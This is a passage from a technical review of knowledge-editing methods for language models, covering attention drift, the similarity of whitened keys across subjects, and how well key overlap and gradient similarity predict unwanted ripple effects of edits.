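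Patching removes the second term of the formula but leaves the first, so the remaining 11.5 per cent may include new content read with the old weights, as well as ordinary copying of the object's name from the prompt.

### Restricting attention during the edit

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

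L(z) + γ Σ D_KL( A ‖ A_z )

L(z) is the editor's original loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A is a head's attention pattern at the last token of the edit prompt in the unedited model, and A_z is its pattern with the trial vector z in place. The sum includes a head only if it now attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. Restricting every head gave worse edit success and specificity.

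The next table gives the percentage of Distract Neighborhood prompts on which the right answer was more probable than the edited object. The first column of figures shows the unedited model's score on the same neighbours without the added statement.

| Model | Unedited, no statement | Unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR | MEMIT | MEMIT + SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 76.4 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 32.6 | 41.6 |
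| GPT-J (6 billion) | 82.4 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 38.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 87.2 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 30.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 83.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 80.6 | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 16.2 | 18.5 |

(For MEMIT in GPT-J, the table again leaves out the row that duplicates Llama 3's.)

With ROME, SADR reverses about 40 to 60 per cent of the loss caused by the edit. With MEMIT, the recovery varies much more, from 73 per cent in Llama 2 to 5 per cent in GPT-NeoX. SADR computes its penalty only on edit prompts, which name one subject, so the improvement extends to prompts that the search never used.

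SADR makes the edited object less probable on paraphrased prompts, a drop that the usual success scores mostly don't reflect. In GPT-J, the edited object was still more probable than the original on 96.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 99.6 per cent for plain ROME, but its average probability fell from 77 to 54 per cent. Some of the gain in specificity may come from a weaker edit. A weaker edit probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues weakened ROME in other ways, such as using fewer optimisation steps or a lower learning rate, they got less specificity than with SADR for the same success.

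GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the table, has the worst scores after ROME and MEMIT edits. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested models up to GPT-J and saw preliminary signs that larger models are less affected. The GPT-NeoX result is evidence against that trend continuing in models larger than GPT-J.

The failure also occurs in editors that do not treat a weight matrix as a linear memory. WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory, and a gate controls when that memory is used. In GPT-J, WISE scored 67.1 on ordinary neighbourhood prompts but only 5.9 when the edit statement was placed before them.

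The damage also depends on whether the edited object could be an answer. Wang and colleagues put edit statements in front of questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. GPT-J's accuracy was 74.1 before editing and 74.4 after editing with ROME, while GPT-NeoX's fell from 76.5 to 72.8.

### A strong value or ordinary copying?

The table can be used to estimate roughly how much of the fall in score comes from copying and how much from the edit. Adding the statement lowers the score by 20 to 23 points in all five unedited models. Editing lowers it further, by between 7 points for ROME in Llama 2 and 50 for ROME in GPT-NeoX. For ROME, copying therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in Llama 2, two fifths in GPT-J and less than a third in GPT-NeoX.

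This subtraction assumes that an edited model copies as much as an unedited one, which may not be true. Niu and colleagues found that models copy more from false statements than from true ones. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" contradicts what the unedited model has learned but matches what the edited model predicts. The edited model may therefore copy "English" less, in which case the subtraction would underestimate the edit's share.

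Copying may matter less in models trained to follow instructions. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a true statement about one subject before a question about another. Accuracy fell from 79.4 to 44.7 per cent in the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but only from 79.2 to 73.0 in the instruction-tuned version. Copying may also matter less in larger models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that false statements had less influence on the larger models in a family ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The five models in the table show no such trend, with losses of 20 to 23 points, but they differ in much more than size.

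Copying can't explain cases where the edited object is missing from the prompt. In the Relation task, edited models often gave that object when asked about the subject's other attributes, even though the questions didn't contain it. If the prompt in the Louvre example mentioned the museum but not Rome, copying can't explain that answer either, though a single example from a small model shows only that this can happen.

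It is less clear what makes the new value too strong. Edits make a model favour a fact far more strongly than training does. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent, while the model gave the new answers 86.6 per cent after ROME edits. At the edited layer, the MLP's direct contribution to the answer's logit was 35 times as large as before. But the length of the altered vector does little to predict the damage. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between the length of the subject's representation after editing and the edited object's probability on the Distract Neighborhood task. How the value attracts attention seems to matter more.

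Wang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to a GPT-2 model while preventing the optimiser from using changes in attention weights to reach its goal, though the weights could still change as a side effect. About half the edits still succeeded with a probability above 95 per cent. These edits all worked on the original prompt, and their specificity on the Distract Neighborhood task was 40.3, compared with 16.0 under ordinary ROME and 56.0 in the unedited model. The ordinary search had therefore caused a large part of the damage by relying on attention changes that these edits didn't need.

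For the other half of the facts, specificity rose from 9.0 to 37.7, but the share of edits that worked fell from 98.4 to 71.4 per cent. Drawing extra attention to the subject seems to be part of how ROME overrides the old answer for these facts.

Holmov and colleagues make the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT edits in general succeed through excessive attention. They trained a single mask that sets selected entries of an edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, after 10 per cent of the entries were removed, the original object ranked above the new one again in 82 per cent of ROME edits not used to train the mask, and attention contributed less to the edited answer. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate from 98 to 38 per cent.

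Those results show that many edits depend on the same part of the matrix, but they don't isolate attention drift. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers add to the answer's logit, which combines both terms of the formula. It increases whether the heads attend more to the subject or read stronger content with the same attention weight. The results for SADR and the easier half of the 100 edits also show that an edit can often succeed with much less drift.

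Two more sets of prompts would better separate copying from the effect of the edited value. The first would name Darrieux without mentioning English, as in "Danielle Darrieux was born in 1917. The native language of Montesquieu is", so any shift towards "English" would have to come from the edit. The second would make the same false statement about a French speaker whose key has a p near zero, which would measure how much the edited model copies when the edited value has almost no effect.

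## How the keys of different subjects are arranged

The share p of an edit that reaches another subject depends on how the model has arranged its subjects' keys. If nearly all keys are at right angles after whitening, an edit to Danielle Darrieux can seriously affect only a few other people through their own names. It would then matter who those people are, and whether their keys overlap with hers because they have something in common with her or because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

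### Measured values of p

Hu and colleagues calculated p in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They chose 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that every model could complete correctly. In each layer, they recorded the key at the last token of each subject and calculated p for every pair of facts in both directions. This gives 16,256 values per layer, excluding comparisons of a fact with itself.

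Most of these values are close to zero in every layer of every model, but a few are much higher. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. In larger models, the values are more tightly concentrated around zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that models with more capacity store facts in directions that are more nearly perpendicular to each other.

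Part of this narrowing should occur in any wider model, because its keys have more coordinates. For a typical key, the average of p² over ordinary text is about 1 divided by the number of coordinates. Keys have 3,072 coordinates in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, so the typical size of p would fall from about 0.018 to 0.008 even if both models arranged their keys in the same way. Names are not a random sample of text, so the measured values may be larger or smaller than these.

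The 128 facts in the sample cover fewer than 128 subjects, because the University of Washington appears twice. The sample also includes both Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia. Some of the highest values therefore come from comparing a subject with itself or with a very similar one.

### What kurtosis leaves out

Hu and colleagues summarise each distribution by its kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (p − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

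Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a narrow peak and a few extreme values has a much higher kurtosis. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tends to rise with model size. Within a model, it is higher in early layers than in late layers. The researchers treat higher kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition.

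But kurtosis would stay the same if every p became ten times as large. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3 whether their standard deviation is 0.005 or 0.5, even though almost any edit to a model with a standard deviation of 0.5 would damage many other facts.

Kurtosis can also rise while the worst cases stay the same. Suppose 14 of the 16,256 values are 1 and the rest follow a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation of the rest is 0.05, the kurtosis is about 78. If it is 0.01, the kurtosis is about 930. Edits cause less damage on average in the second case, but an edit to a subject in one of the pairs with a value of 1 still affects the other subject in full.

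Something similar seems to happen in the real models. Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest values at layer 0, the first layer, for four models. All 20 are above 0.5 in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Large, 16 are at least 0.5. In GPT-J, the first 14 are all 1.00 and the next is 0.13. GPT-J, the largest model, therefore has fewer pairs that overlap partly but more that overlap completely. It also has the highest kurtosis at this layer, so by this measure it has the weakest superposition, although it gives some pairs of different subjects the same key.

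For predicting bleed-over, it would be more useful to report the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.4, which was enough to change an answer in the earlier example. A sample of 128 facts is rather small for estimating that share. If only one pair in 10,000 overlaps strongly, the sample's 8,128 pairs would often contain none. At the same rate, CounterFact's 20,391 subjects would form about 20,000 strongly overlapping pairs, so each subject would be in about two of them on average.

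### Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky

Hu and colleagues most discuss the pair of Vladimir Mayakovsky, a poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a Soviet dissident, who were both native speakers of Russian. They say p for this pair is above 0.95 in all four models, but their tables also contain lower values. The table below shows several pairs at layer 0, with the edited subject first. The sign ≤ marks values that are not among a model's 20 highest and so are at most the lowest value on that list.

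| Edited subject → other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayakovsky → Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Bukovsky → Mayakovsky | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1 → Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5 → Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | ≤ 0.07 |
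| Internet Explorer 6 → Internet Explorer 5 | ≤ 0.61 | ≤ 0.53 | 0.68 | ≤ 0.07 |
| Mayakovsky → Nekrasov | ≤ 0.61 | ≤ 0.53 | ≤ 0.35 | ≤ 0.07 |

Values in both directions make it possible to separate the angle between two keys from their lengths. When the two values of p are multiplied, the lengths cancel:

p(kₑ, kⱼ) × p(kⱼ, kₑ) = cos²(zₑ, zⱼ)

The whitened cosine is therefore about 0.92 for the two Vladimirs in GPT-2 Small. It is at most about 0.71 for the two versions of Internet Explorer in GPT-2 Medium, although p is 0.94 in one direction. Much of that 0.94 comes from a difference in length, as in the earlier worked example.

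Hu and colleagues predict that an edit at layer 0 that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French would also make the model answer French for Bukovsky. They do not report making this edit. In an appendix experiment, they instead edit GPT-J many times in a row with ROME to show that the model gradually forgets unrelated facts.

Even a successful test at layer 0 would be weak evidence about ordinary edits, because ROME and MEMIT change later layers. The lists of named pairs cover only layer 0, so they do not show how close the two Vladimirs' keys are in the layers that editing methods normally change.

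GPT-J's design explains why p is exactly 1 at layer 0. In GPT-2, each layer's attention adds its output to the running representation before the MLP receives it. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP receive the same input, and the model does not add position information to its token vectors. The MLP at layer 0 therefore receives only the current token's vector, so its key at the end of a name depends only on the last token.

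Any two names that end in the same token must then have p = 1 at this layer. The 14 values of 1.00 come from seven pairs, and the names in each pair end in the same word, digit or group of letters. The pairs include Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, Ilya Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov, and the two operating systems in the table. If Tchaikovsky's name ends in the same token as Mayakovsky's, an edit to Mayakovsky at layer 0 would also affect Tchaikovsky.

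Pairs with related meanings but different endings confirm this. Mayakovsky and Nekrasov were both Russian poets, but p between them is at most 0.07 in GPT-J, as it is between two consecutive versions of Internet Explorer. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 come from different companies, but both names end in "1" and p between them is 1.00.

This changes the interpretation of two patterns that Hu and colleagues describe. They observe that the same pairs overlap in models with different architectures and training data, and suggest that the underlying facts must be closely related. But GPT-J uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, so the names end in the same tokens in all four models. Hu and colleagues also take the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 in GPT-J as a sign that larger models can make finer distinctions. But at this layer, GPT-J can't distinguish the names in the top seven pairs, and the sharp drop follows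 from its design.

In GPT-2, other parts of the name can affect the key at layer 0, because attention runs before the MLP. For example, Windows 2000 and Windows Vista have a p of 0.68 in GPT-2 Small, although they end differently. Most of the pairs at the top of that model's list still share an ending.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) argues that two different combinations of prompt and subject will almost never produce the same key. GPT-J's first layer is a counterexample because identical inputs produce identical keys, no matter how many coordinates the keys have. The claim is more plausible in later layers, where attention has added information from the rest of the name to the representation of its last token.

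### Raw keys and whitened keys

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues measured unwhitened keys in the layers that editors use. The average cosine between the keys of different subjects was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. By default they used layer 8, the last layer they edit, but they also found averages near zero in layers 7 to 11. A check of 200 pairs in two layers of Qwen2.5-14B gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that the keys of different subjects are naturally almost at right angles.

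Hu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared the angles between keys before and after whitening in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Most angles were close to 90 degrees after whitening, but the keys showed no such tendency before it.

Hu and colleagues measured these angles in the last layer, while Liu and colleagues measured theirs in the early and middle layers. The last layer comes just before the model predicts the next word, and many names are followed by the same few words, such as "is" and "was", so their keys may be more similar there. The two studies may also have used different versions of Llama 3.1, since Liu and colleagues used the one trained to follow instructions.

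The studies also summarise the keys differently. Liu and colleagues report averages, in which positive and negative cosines can cancel. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.5 and the other half had −0.42, the average would be 0.04. A plot of all the angles, like the one from Hu and colleagues, would show that few of these pairs were close to a right angle. We can't conclude that the findings contradict each other without both measurements for the same model and layer.

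The average cosine can be near zero even if a few pairs of subjects have very similar keys. If one pair in 1,000 had identical keys, the average would rise by only 0.001. The keys of the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16 are a milder example, with a cosine of about 0.5. These names end in different digits, so keys at this depth can overlap even when the subjects' final tokens differ.

An average cosine of 0.11 is also much larger than that of random directions. Keys in Llama 3.1 have 14,336 coordinates, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.008. The keys must therefore have something in common. If they all had the same length and each were the sum of one vector common to all subjects and an independent part, an average cosine of 0.11 would mean that the common vector accounts for 11 per cent of each key's squared length. *SUIT* (2025) makes a similar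 assumption, dividing keys into features specific to one entity and general features that many entities activate.

Whitening gives less weight to such a common vector, which may be one reason why whitened keys are closer to right angles. But whitening can also bring some keys closer together, so a raw cosine can't replace p for editors that use C.

### Shared features or too little space

Hu and colleagues call any overlap between whitened keys "knowledge superposition". *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) takes the usual, narrower definition of superposition from earlier work on toy models. That definition requires more features than neurons and concerns the directions of individual features, whereas the key of a person's name may combine many features.

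Two keys can therefore overlap in a model without superposition. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and uses one for each of three features at right angles: "Russian speaker", "poet" and "dissident". Mayakovsky's key is the sum of the first two, and Bukovsky's is the sum of "Russian speaker" and "dissident". If the features are equally strong, the cosine between the keys is 0.5, and the overlap comes entirely from "Russian speaker", the feature both men share.

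Now suppose the model has more features than dimensions and gives the unrelated features "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" directions 60 degrees apart. A key containing only the first feature and a key containing only the second would also have a cosine of 0.5. An editor that treats all directions equally would leak half of its change in both cases, so the value of p doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

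*Knowledge in Superposition* claims that a model can be edited without side effects if and only if it has no superposition. This is true under the paper's definition, in which superposition means that p is not zero. Under the narrower definition, the claim is false for the first example. Adding dimensions would not prevent side effects in that example either, because the two men would still share a feature.

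In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between incidental and structural interference among features. Incidental interference occurs when a model reuses dimensions for features that rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference occurs when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are.

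Both can occur in a model that has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. In one of their examples, a model represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point in three directions 120 degrees apart in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate line. Five features in three dimensions is superposition even in the strict sense, but only features from the same group overlap.

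*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. In its experiments with synthetic data and internet text, features that tended to occur together often received overlapping directions, so they supported one another instead of causing errors. This produced clusters of related meanings, especially when the model had very little space. Finding that overlapping subjects are related therefore does not rule out superposition, because lack of space may push related features together.

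### What the overlapping pairs have in common

In GPT-J's first layer, the highest values occur because the two names in a pair share a token, which gives the MLP the same input for both. The number of dimensions plays no part in this overlap, and the shared token may have little connection with what the names mean. The high values in the GPT-2 models probably have much the same cause, with some influence from the rest of the name. The small values around zero fit better with superposition, or with the accidental overlaps that occur between almost any directions in a large space.

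Subjects with related meanings also seem to have keys that are close together. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest, after whitening, to those of CounterFact subjects in Llama 2. They excluded matches that contained the same subject token. The closest key to Michael Jordan's came from a passage about basketball ending with "Kobe". The closest to that of the BMW Z3, a sports car, came from a passage ending with "The Toyota Celica".

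These matches show that keys can be relatively close without a shared ending, but they don't show how much of an edit would leak. The scores are the numerator of p, kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ, and aren't divided by the subject's score with itself. Jordan and Kobe's score of about 3,899 could therefore be a large or small share of Jordan's own score. Each match is also the best of many millions of candidates, and the exclusion removed many pairs that might have been close because of their wording, so the search can't show whether wording or meaning matters more.

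The same researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each subject, as "Republic of Slovenia" rephrases "Slovenia", and compared the new key with the original. The new keys generally scored below 0.4 on a scale where the original key scores 1. Two names for the same thing can therefore have keys that are much further apart than those of Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in the first layer of GPT-2, although the two comparisons used different models and probably different layers.

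*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. The researchers used MEMIT to make batches of edits to Llama 3 and found that 86 per cent succeeded when the facts had little in common. When all the facts were of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", the success rate was 71 per cent in French, 64 per cent in Chinese and 56 per cent in a mixture of the two. They attribute the difference to the fact that all statements about capitals share a region of the model's representations.

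This fits the idea that related subjects share features, but Yu and colleagues did not compare keys or measure whether the edits changed other facts. They measured only whether the edits succeeded. The groups also contained different facts, some of which may have been harder to edit. The conflict could instead arise among the values, because every edit about a capital installs the name of a city.

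### How to tell the causes apart

One way to separate the causes is to compare models of different widths. Overlap that comes from lack of space should shrink as the number of dimensions grows, while overlap that comes from shared features should remain. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, provide a formula that makes this comparison more precise. They constructed MLPs that store a given list of facts and calculated how strongly the other facts interfere when the MLP retrieves one of them. If the inputs for the different facts are spread evenly in all directions, the limit they derive for this interference is proportional to

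√(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of coordinates in a key and d is the number of dimensions in the MLP's input. These facts are unrelated, so the interference comes only from lack of space, and it falls as m grows.

For inputs that are not spread evenly, they multiply this limit by several factors. One is a "key crowding penalty":

P = √E / √(F/m)

E is the largest sum of squared overlaps between any one fact's key and all the others. Multiplying the limit by this penalty gives √(E log F / d), in which m no longer appears. If the other factors stay the same, a wider MLP therefore reduces the interference only if it makes E smaller. E falls as the MLP gets wider when the inputs are evenly spread, but the keys of two names with identical inputs overlap completely at any width.

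Hu and colleagues measured roughly this pattern. In larger models, the peak around zero is narrower, but some values close to 1 remain. However, GPT-J differs from the GPT-2 models in architecture and training data as well as width. The Pythia models would suit this test better because they share their training data and basic design. The test would require following the same pairs of subjects through the layers that editors use and reporting their values of p instead of a single kurtosis for each layer.

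A second test would divide the overlap between two keys into its sources. Suppose that each whitened key is a sum of features with directions fᵢ, and that aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of feature i in the two keys. Then

zₑ·zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ‖fᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₗ aᵢbₗ(fᵢ·fₗ)

The first sum comes from features that are active in both keys. If it accounts for most of p, the keys overlap mainly because the two subjects share features. The second sum comes from overlap between the directions of different features. If those features rarely occur together in text, they are probably unrelated features that the model has given overlapping directions. If they often occur together, the overlap may reflect a real relationship, as with the days of the week.

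For this test, researchers would need to know the features. They could estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The result would then depend on how good the estimates were. The autoencoder might miss a feature that two subjects share, or split one feature into several overlapping ones. Splitting a shared feature would move some of the overlap it causes from the first sum to the second, where it would look like superposition.

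## Whether key similarity predicts which facts change

If keys determine where an edit does damage, then across many pairs of an edited fact and a test fact, answers about the test fact should change more as p rises and stay the same when p is near zero. The cleanest test would pair facts that have different subjects but the same relation, so that q, the share of the change in value that carries over to the tested relation, is close to 1. Researchers would first compute p in the edited layer, then make each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measure how much the scores for each test fact change.

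The closest existing studies differ from this design. Some use raw cosines, which don't determine how much a ROME or MEMIT edit leaks, and most look mainly at facts about the edited subject, where p hardly varies. Duan and colleagues, for example, compared key cosines only to study whether a second edit destroys the first.

### Key cosine and ripple effects

Suppose an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady should then change too, while the capital and the currency should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted facts related to edits from RippleEdits into these two groups. They applied one edit at a time to GPT-J and calculated two scores. Among the facts that should change, the positive ripple rate is the share for which the edited model gives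 the right new answer. Among the facts that should stay the same, the negative ripple rate is the share that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it.

| Editor | Positive ripple rate (%) | Negative ripple rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

GLAME is a version of rank-one editing that uses a knowledge graph to work out what else should change. The denominator of the negative rate includes facts that GPT-J never knew, so the edits destroyed at least this share of the answers it did know.

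To test whether keys predict these rates, the researchers calculated the raw cosine between the edited fact's key and a related fact's key, which they call key-space coupling. For each edit, they averaged this cosine over the facts that should not change. They then divided the edits into three equal groups by this average and compared the groups' negative ripple rates. They repeated the analysis for the facts that should change, using positive ripple rates.

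Damage rose with the cosine similarity between keys, as the key-based account predicts. Wanted changes were most common at moderate similarity and could become rarer when the keys were very similar.

Huang and colleagues explain the second result by the distance between target values, meaning the values that the layer would have to return for each fact to come out right. If one matrix Ŵ returns v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂, then

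‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖

where ‖Ŵ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Two very similar keys can therefore have very different values only if the matrix stretches some directions strongly. In the example, a leak with p near 1 gives the First Lady question almost the same change in value that produces "Trump", but that question needs "Melania Trump". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not group the edits by the distance between target values, so they haven't shown that this distance accounts for the trend.

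The rise in damage is also weaker evidence for the key-based account than it looks. The facts that should stay unchanged are about the edited subject. If the researchers read the key at the last token of the name, as editors do, the cosines can differ only because of the words before the name, which usually express the relation. Two relations with similar wording may also have a high q, so the damage could rise with key cosine even if the small differences between keys had no effect. The result provides little evidence about different subjects such as Darrieux and Montesquieu.

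The measure is also a raw cosine, which can't replace p. AlphaEdit's projection also affects how much an edit changes other facts, but the researchers used the same three groups for all five editors.

Damage was more clearly related to how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay the same were clustered. The tighter the cluster, the more of those facts an edit damaged. The formula for p doesn't explain this, because the leak to one fact doesn't depend on where the other unedited facts lie. But clustering is related to key cosine. For keys of unit length, the average squared distance from their mean is at most 2(1 − c), where c is their average cosine with the edited key, so if c is 0.95, the keys must lie close together. Clustering may predict damage partly because tight clusters often lie near the edited key.

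These results are all correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Their own editing method, JNO, comes closer to an intervention. While it searches for new values, it adds a penalty for each fact that it edits, proportional to

(1 + d) ‖v − Wk‖²

where d is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between that fact's key and the key of any fact that should stay. When they removed this penalty in Llama 3, relation specificity fell from 72.4 to 56.1. But removing it also removes the ordinary limit on how far a value can move, which would reduce damage whatever the keys were. The cosine can at most double the penalty. To isolate its effect, they would have to keep the penalty and give d the same value for every fact.

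### Large leaks that change no answers

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, used a measure that does include C. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so the researchers knew everything the models had learned. In one set of facts, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge graphs. Each prompt was one token for the subject and one for the relation, and the model had to supply the object. After training, the models answered about 99 per cent of prompts correctly.

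The researchers then made ROME edits in the first layer and measured how strongly the weight change Δ acts on the key k of another fact. In this report's notation, their measure is

m = ‖δ‖ · p

up to sign, which is the length of the leak. The table compares facts that share the edited subject with facts that share only the edited relation.

| Links and number of layers | Same subject: answers kept (%) | Same relation: answers kept (%) | Same subject: average m | Same relation: average m |
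|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 | 57.2 | 99.96 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Even, 12 | 39.6 | 99.75 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Even, 24 | 35.9 | 99.05 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Uneven, 6 | 47.6 | 99.86 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Uneven, 12 | 24.8 | 99.93 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Uneven, 24 | 16.5 | 99.80 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Takahashi and colleagues point out that m is larger for facts about the same subject in every model, and treat this as the reason those facts are damaged more. The difference is in the right direction but too small to explain the gap in damage. In the last row, leaks for other subjects were 80 per cent as long as those for the edited subject, yet 99.8 per cent of answers about other subjects survived, compared with 16.5 per cent for the edited subject. If p alone determined the damage, a leak one fifth shorter could hardly reduce it from almost total to almost none.

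Some of these leaks may be less harmful than their length suggests, because an average length would not show whether p is negative. Each entity also had five names. If the averages for the same subject include prompts with a different name, p at those prompts would be below 1, and the ratio of 0.8 would overstate p for other subjects. The comparison assumes that the researchers read k at the subject's token.

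Even so, the result suggests that the same change in value can affect subjects differently. The change δ = vₑ − Wkₑ adds the new value and subtracts the old one. For the edited subject, the subtraction removes information that its other facts depend on. Another subject keeps its own value with the leak added to it, and later layers may still be able to read that original value. Researchers could test this by adding vₑ and subtracting Wkₑ in separate runs, then comparing the damage to the edited subject's other facts with the damage to facts about other subjects.

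This would also help explain why edits change so few answers about CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. The linear readout used earlier assumes that a leak affects Montesquieu's answer in the same way as Darrieux's. If leaks into other subjects have little effect on later layers, a low rate of damage doesn't imply a low p.

### Subjects that cause more damage

Takahashi and colleagues also looked for properties of a subject that predict how much damage editing it will do. They measured damage as the drop in the model's accuracy over all its facts. One predictor was the subject's number of links to other entities, which had a rank correlation with damage of between 0.82 and 0.94 in the models with uneven links.

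Shared keys would produce this pattern because well-connected subjects have more facts to lose. If an edit destroys half of the answers about its subject and almost nothing else, a subject with 40 facts loses 20 answers and a subject with 4 loses 2. Editing a well-connected subject would then cause more damage even if each of its facts were no more fragile. In the models with even links, where subjects differ less in their number of links, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.33. The paper calls this insignificant, although it reports p-values of 0.0002 or lower.

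A second predictor was how far the edit moved the subject's representation in the first layer. The researchers take a large movement as a sign that the model had firmly embedded the old representation. By the update formula, this distance is the length of δ, provided that the test uses the same key as the editor. The distance correlated with damage at about 0.3 in the models with even links. With uneven links, the correlation was 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller models but −0.05 in the largest. Larger changes in value therefore don't reliably do more damage, even though the leak, p·δ, is proportional to δ.

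### Which of the subject's other facts change

A subject's facts share a key, so predicting which of them will change requires a measure that varies with the relation. In the synthetic models, the facts that changed had relations more similar to the edited one. With six layers and even links, for example, the average similarity between relation vectors was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for those that didn't, and the average was higher for changed facts in all six models. This fits a role for q, although the real relations in FINE-KED showed no such consistent pattern.

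Object density, meaning how many other objects have representations close to that of the fact's own object, was a weaker predictor. Takahashi and colleagues expected a small disturbance to change the answer more easily where objects are close together. Affected facts did have higher object density in five models, but often only slightly (0.624 against 0.622 in one case), and in the sixth they had lower density.

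Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a predictor called GradSim that can be computed for any pair of facts before an edit. For each fact, they took the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to the model's weights, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect that probability. GradSim is the cosine similarity of the two gradients.

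GradSim looks like a rival to key similarity, but it partly contains it. Consider only one output matrix W and one token in each prompt. If g is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output, the gradient with respect to W is gkᵀ, so

GradSim = cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)

Much like q, the first factor measures whether the two answers respond to the same changes in value. The second factor is the raw key cosine. With more tokens and layers, GradSim combines many such products. For two facts about Darrieux, the key cosine at her name is close to 1, so GradSim depends mostly on the gradients in value.

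Qin and colleagues tested GradSim after ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, higher GradSim was associated with larger gains for the new correct answer, with correlations of up to 0.85. But the data fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

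They found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same, so GradSim predicts wanted changes but not damage. Huang and colleagues found much the same when they limited the measure to the edited layer. This version was more closely associated with wanted changes than with unwanted ones.

One reason may be that GradSim uses the original answers to both questions, so it doesn't measure how easily the edited object spreads to the second question.

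Qin and colleagues did look at the edited object for one type of error. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language he speaks. In such cases, the gradient for the wrong answer ("Syria") was much more similar to the gradient for the edited fact than the gradient for the correct answer ("Arabic") was. This supports the earlier suggestion that q can be high for the edited object even when the gradients for the correct answers are almost at right angles.

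Negated prompts show the same problem. After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The name comes before "not", so its key is the same with or without the negation, and the gradients for the two statements were very similar. The later layers would have had to use the negation to suppress the new value, and they didn't.

### Distorted representations

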